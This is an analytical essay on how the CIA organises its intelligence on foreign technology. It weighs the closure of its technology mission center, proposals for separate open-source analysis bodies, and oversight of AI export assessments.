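DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 would be a natural test of how well the agencies were assessing foreign AI progress. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the approach only months before, and most American companies had not yet publicly matched it. The release startled investors and many Western commentators.

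That does not make it a technical surprise for the CIA, which can know things that investors do not. Part of the warning was public. DeepSeek mentioned in its V3 report of December 2024 that it had improved V3 by distilling reasoning ability from one of its own "DeepSeek R1 series" models. A careful reader could have learned, weeks before the release, that the company had a reasoning model good enough to teach its other models. A good analyst should have noticed this, but no public evidence shows whether one did.

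The evidence from after R1's release also does not show whether the CIA had expected it. The threat assessment published two months later does not mention DeepSeek in its passage on AI. The agencies may have expected R1 and seen no need to discuss it, or they may not have worked out what to say. Most likely, an unclassified summary was the wrong place for a judgment about one company. The House committee's remark about an "often-cited" 18-month lead suggests that many people in Washington had underestimated China, but the CIA may not have been among them.

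Answering the question would require seeing what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek before January 2025, but no such document is public. No source attributes a judgment about the company to the technology center, which was still operating at the time.

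## Whether technology intelligence needs its own center

Burns, Patel, Ratcliffe and Ellis have all called technology one of the CIA's most important subjects, but they disagree about where the people who study it should work. Burns gave them a mission center, which Ratcliffe later closed. Ratcliffe has never publicly explained why, so more is known about Patel's reasons than his.

### The case for a center

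Burns said little in public about why technology needed its own unit, beyond technology's importance to the rivalry with China. Patel, in *A CIA Veteran on the Agency’s Technology Mission*, said the center looked at "the entire ecosystem of the technology." A battery, for example, depends on mines, refineries and factories in several countries as well as on chemistry. An Africa analyst might notice a Chinese company buying a mine, and a chemist in another office might read about a new battery design that needs the same metal. Neither would have much reason to worry without the other's information.

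Patel also said that the urgent subject keeps changing. Analysts had followed critical minerals for years before the minerals became a pressing issue, and AI and new sources of power were now competing for the same attention. A permanent center could keep a specialist on a subject while nobody was asking about it, whereas a regional office in the middle of a war might move that person to other work.

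Companies know where a technology is heading, but their boards and shareholders may not like them talking to a spy agency. Patel said that the center's energy and economics experts gave it "some unique leverage" because companies also care about oil markets and supply chains, so the CIA had something to offer them in return.

Patel modeled the center's structure on the CIA's Counterterrorism Center. When she joined the agency, analysts and operations officers worked in "their little stovepipes." The Counterterrorism Center put them together with targeteers, who work out which people the agency should pursue. Patel wanted to keep these jobs separate because each requires its own training. But when they work together, an analyst who knows which team trains a Chinese laboratory's models can tell an operations officer whom to approach, and the new source can then answer the analyst's next question.

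The comparison with the Counterterrorism Center may overstate how much the structure matters. The Intercept (2015) described that center as a once small and "somewhat maligned" office that became powerful after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and went on to direct lethal operations, including drone strikes. The attacks gave its work an urgency that a technology center would not have had. It could also act on what it learned, whereas a technology center mostly produces warnings that another department has to act on.

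### The case for spreading the work out

Ratcliffe said in his June 2026 speech that technology should be "embedded" in the agency's work across every mission and location. He wants more officers to be as comfortable with code as with human sources. He also complained of a culture that had put "bureaucracy over agility." Ellis, who wants to hire more science and engineering graduates, told Axios that the coming staff cuts were "actually an opportunity in some ways" to reshape the workforce.

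The best argument against a technology center that can be drawn from these remarks is that it lets everyone else treat technology as somebody else's job. An officer in the Middle East who doesn't recognize an important chip deal won't report it, so even the best analysts at headquarters will have no report to study.

The agency also had many technology offices. The CIA described the technology center and the CTO as partners of two directorates that already worked on technology. Merging some of these offices could save money and spare companies from explaining the same product to several parts of the agency.

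However, neither Ratcliffe nor Ellis has said that this is why the center closed. The idea that it duplicated other offices comes from The Record, which did not attribute it to any official. Ratcliffe's remarks about embedding technology are mostly about officers using it, which would not rule out keeping a center to study foreign technology such as Chinese chips.

Ratcliffe created a center for cyber, so he doesn't object to centers for subjects that cross regions. He probably thought the Transnational and Technology Mission Center wasn't worth keeping. But one of his own comparisons supports having a center for technology. He said in the speech that it "would not be misplaced" to liken the abilities of frontier AI models to "digital nuclear weapons." Nuclear weapons also matter in several regions, and the CIA has kept a mission center for weapons since 2015.

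### Proposals for a body outside the CIA

Much of the evidence about foreign technology is public, and an agency built to steal secrets may not be the best place to study it. Several former officials, researchers and senators have proposed a new body for some or all of this work.

*Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, recommended creating an open-source organization and a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the think tank, and its intelligence advisers included Meyerriecks, who had reviewed the CIA's technology work for Burns. The project's staff wrote that the CIA produced economic intelligence but that security concerns limited its work with outside providers. The techno-economic center would combine the Commerce Department's industry data with secret reporting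 and warn companies as well as officials.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's options for the techno-economic center ranged from an independent agency to an expanded version of Patel's center at the CIA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In January 2025, the project's *Memos to the President* urged the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, to take over the CIA's Open Source Enterprise and add at least 100 employees. The project wrote that private researchers were already ahead of the agencies on subjects such as China's domestic chip production.

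*Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), went further and proposed a national center for analyzing science and technology that would be independent of the intelligence agencies, as the National Science Foundation is. By CSET's count, China has more than 60,000 people monitoring foreign science and technology through open sources, and the United States has nothing similar.

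CSET also gave a legal reason, saying that the laws governing the intelligence agencies make it harder for them to compare foreign abilities with American ones, which an estimate of the AI gap requires. The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2025 plan assigned these comparisons to the intelligence director's staff, so the group apparently saw no such obstacle.

Senators Bennet, Sasse and Warner also pointed out, in *The American Technology Leadership Act*, that the Pentagon compares American tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but that nobody did the same for AI or quantum computing. They proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to do this. Senator Todd Young joined Bennet and Warner in proposing it again in June 2023, according to his office's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023). The Commerce Department's CAISI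 has since compared Chinese and American AI models, so the work doesn't require a spy agency. But CAISI has stopped publishing, and a new public body could stop too.

Usher (2024), a retired CIA executive who had joined the Special Competitive Studies Project, made a narrower proposal in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*. He wanted a separate agency within the intelligence community that would begin by buying and sharing data and might later produce technology assessments. His main complaint was that open-source units inside larger agencies struggle to get resources and influence. The article presents one side of a debate, since it grew out of a panel discussion for which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence had asked him to argue for a new agency.

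Usher also gave a good reason to doubt CSET's plan. In his experience, senior officials rarely ask for unclassified assessments, because they want the best analysis from every available source. An independent center could read Chinese papers, but it couldn't recruit an engineer as a source to explain which results were exaggerated.

The CIA could answer Usher by pointing to its Open Source Enterprise, which was already coordinating open-source work for all the agencies, according to *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, published in the same CIA journal as his article. Critics thought the unit was doing the job badly. Lawfare's *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency* cites a 2022 study by the research organization RAND, which concluded that the unit "had ample opportunity to change." Ratcliffe has since taken open-source work away from the directorate that housed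 the unit, so this part of the debate is out of date.

Recent changes have mostly kept the work in existing agencies. According to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency merged its open-source unit with a center that analyzes captured documents and other media. An agency official said the combined teams were doing much deeper analysis. This somewhat supports merging similar offices, although the official was praising his own agency's decision. It is weaker support for Ratcliffe's change, because he divided one center among several offices instead of combining units.

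### What center status brings

The best public evidence comes from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which Ratcliffe promoted in the same reorganization. The Record reported that the center's head now reports directly to Ratcliffe and that the center has priority access to resources and staff. A former Trump administration official said the change would bring the center "some more money" and make it "more of a player at the table." A former intelligence official said a director creates a mission center because a subject is self-evidently important or because the director has decided to make it a priority.

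If they are right, technology intelligence lost something when its center closed. But another former official called the cyber center a "huge outfit with a huge budget," and it had spent the previous ten years inside a directorate, so a unit can evidently be well funded without being a mission center. The technology center may have had little money despite its title. All three officials were anonymous, and none gave a figure or compared the two units.

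Settling the question would require comparing the number of officers studying foreign technology, and their budget, just before the closure and a year after it. If both grew, losing the title of center did little harm. Access to the director is harder to measure, but his calendar would show how often he met the people responsible for technology.

### Whether the mandate was too broad

The center's subjects ran from AI to climate change and global health. Economics belongs with technology, because an estimate of how many AI chips China can run depends partly on its electricity supply. Health overlaps with biotechnology. Including climate is harder to justify, because although a climate analyst may know something useful about batteries, a drought forecast has little to do with semiconductors. The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2025 memo listed climate change among the "non-priority issues"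 that open-source units could cover cheaply.

Covering many subjects can also distract a center's leaders. If an epidemic breaks out, the head of a center that also covers health has less time for chips. But Ratcliffe could have moved climate and health elsewhere and kept the rest, so this is a better argument for a smaller center than for having no center.

The long list of subjects may not have been much of a problem in practice, given how little Patel said about climate and health. If nine-tenths of her officers worked on technology and economics, the other subjects took few officers away from that work. Staffing records by subject would show whether that many did.

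### Whether AI can be separated from China

Ellis counts keeping American companies ahead in AI as part of the priority on China. Combining the two makes sense for Chinese AI. An analyst studying a Beijing laboratory needs to read Chinese and understand how the Communist Party treats private companies, and the China Mission Center is the obvious place to find such people. China also deliberately links its civilian and military industries, so analysts who study its army and those who study its AI companies need each other's work.

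But many questions about AI involve a third country. Suppose a Gulf state wants to buy advanced American chips. American officials would need to know whether that state can stop companies from reselling them, how closely its businesses work with Chinese ones, and what China could do with the chips. The CIA's Near East center would probably know the most about the first question, and its China center about the last. Both would need someone who understands chips.

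The Senate Intelligence Committee wants questions like these answered before the government licenses exports of advanced AI technology. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) calls for an intelligence assessment of each buyer's export controls and dealings with China. But some uses of AI, such as the terrorist propaganda that Patel mentioned, have no necessary link to China.

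The CIA could test this by sorting its AI reports by the country or group they cover. If nearly all of them were about China, the work would fit best in the China center. If a third were about Gulf data centers or terrorist groups, the agency would have a stronger reason to keep AI specialists together.

### Operations and analysis

Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reported in November that Ratcliffe was strengthening operations at the expense of analysis, and that analysts had noticed. The CIA's official biography of him fits this description. It lists three operations and a 25 percent increase in foreign intelligence collection, but gives no figure for analysis. Still, the biography is weak evidence, because the agency can publicize a successful raid but usually has to keep a good assessment secret.

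If the report is right, it matters a great deal for technology intelligence. A stolen training plan is of little use until someone who understands AI has read it, and much of the other evidence is public material that also needs expert readers. If the agency collects 25 percent more with the same number of analysts, each has 25 percent more to read. The closure may have been part of a shift toward operations, but no public evidence connects the two. To start, it would help to know how many analysts worked on technology before and after the closure, and what share of new reports they used in finished assessments.

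### Who answers for a missed advance

While the center existed, Congress could have asked Patel why the CIA had missed a foreign breakthrough, though she could have said that a Chinese one was the China center's responsibility. Now the head of the China center is the obvious person to ask about Chinese AI, but it is much less clear who would answer for missing a Russian advance in quantum computing. The head of the Europe and Eurasia center could reasonably say that the war in Ukraine took priority.

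The CIA may have secretly assigned each technology to a particular official, and a list of those assignments would answer much of this objection. Knowing what the agency does after it misses a development would also help. A serious review would establish who had the evidence, who should have put it together and why no one issued a warning. If the agency did miss DeepSeek's R1, that would be a natural first case.

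The Senate committee wants an office outside the CIA to lead security assessments of AI exports. It wrote that it was "unaware of any formal mechanism" for getting a full assessment to the president and Congress before an important export. Its plan would require the director of national intelligence to deliver one at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a license. The National Intelligence Council, which answers to the director, would produce it with help from the CIA and other agencies.

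The council depends partly on analysts borrowed from those agencies. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA's reluctance to lend its people was disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could end up responsible for the assessments without enough analysts to write them.
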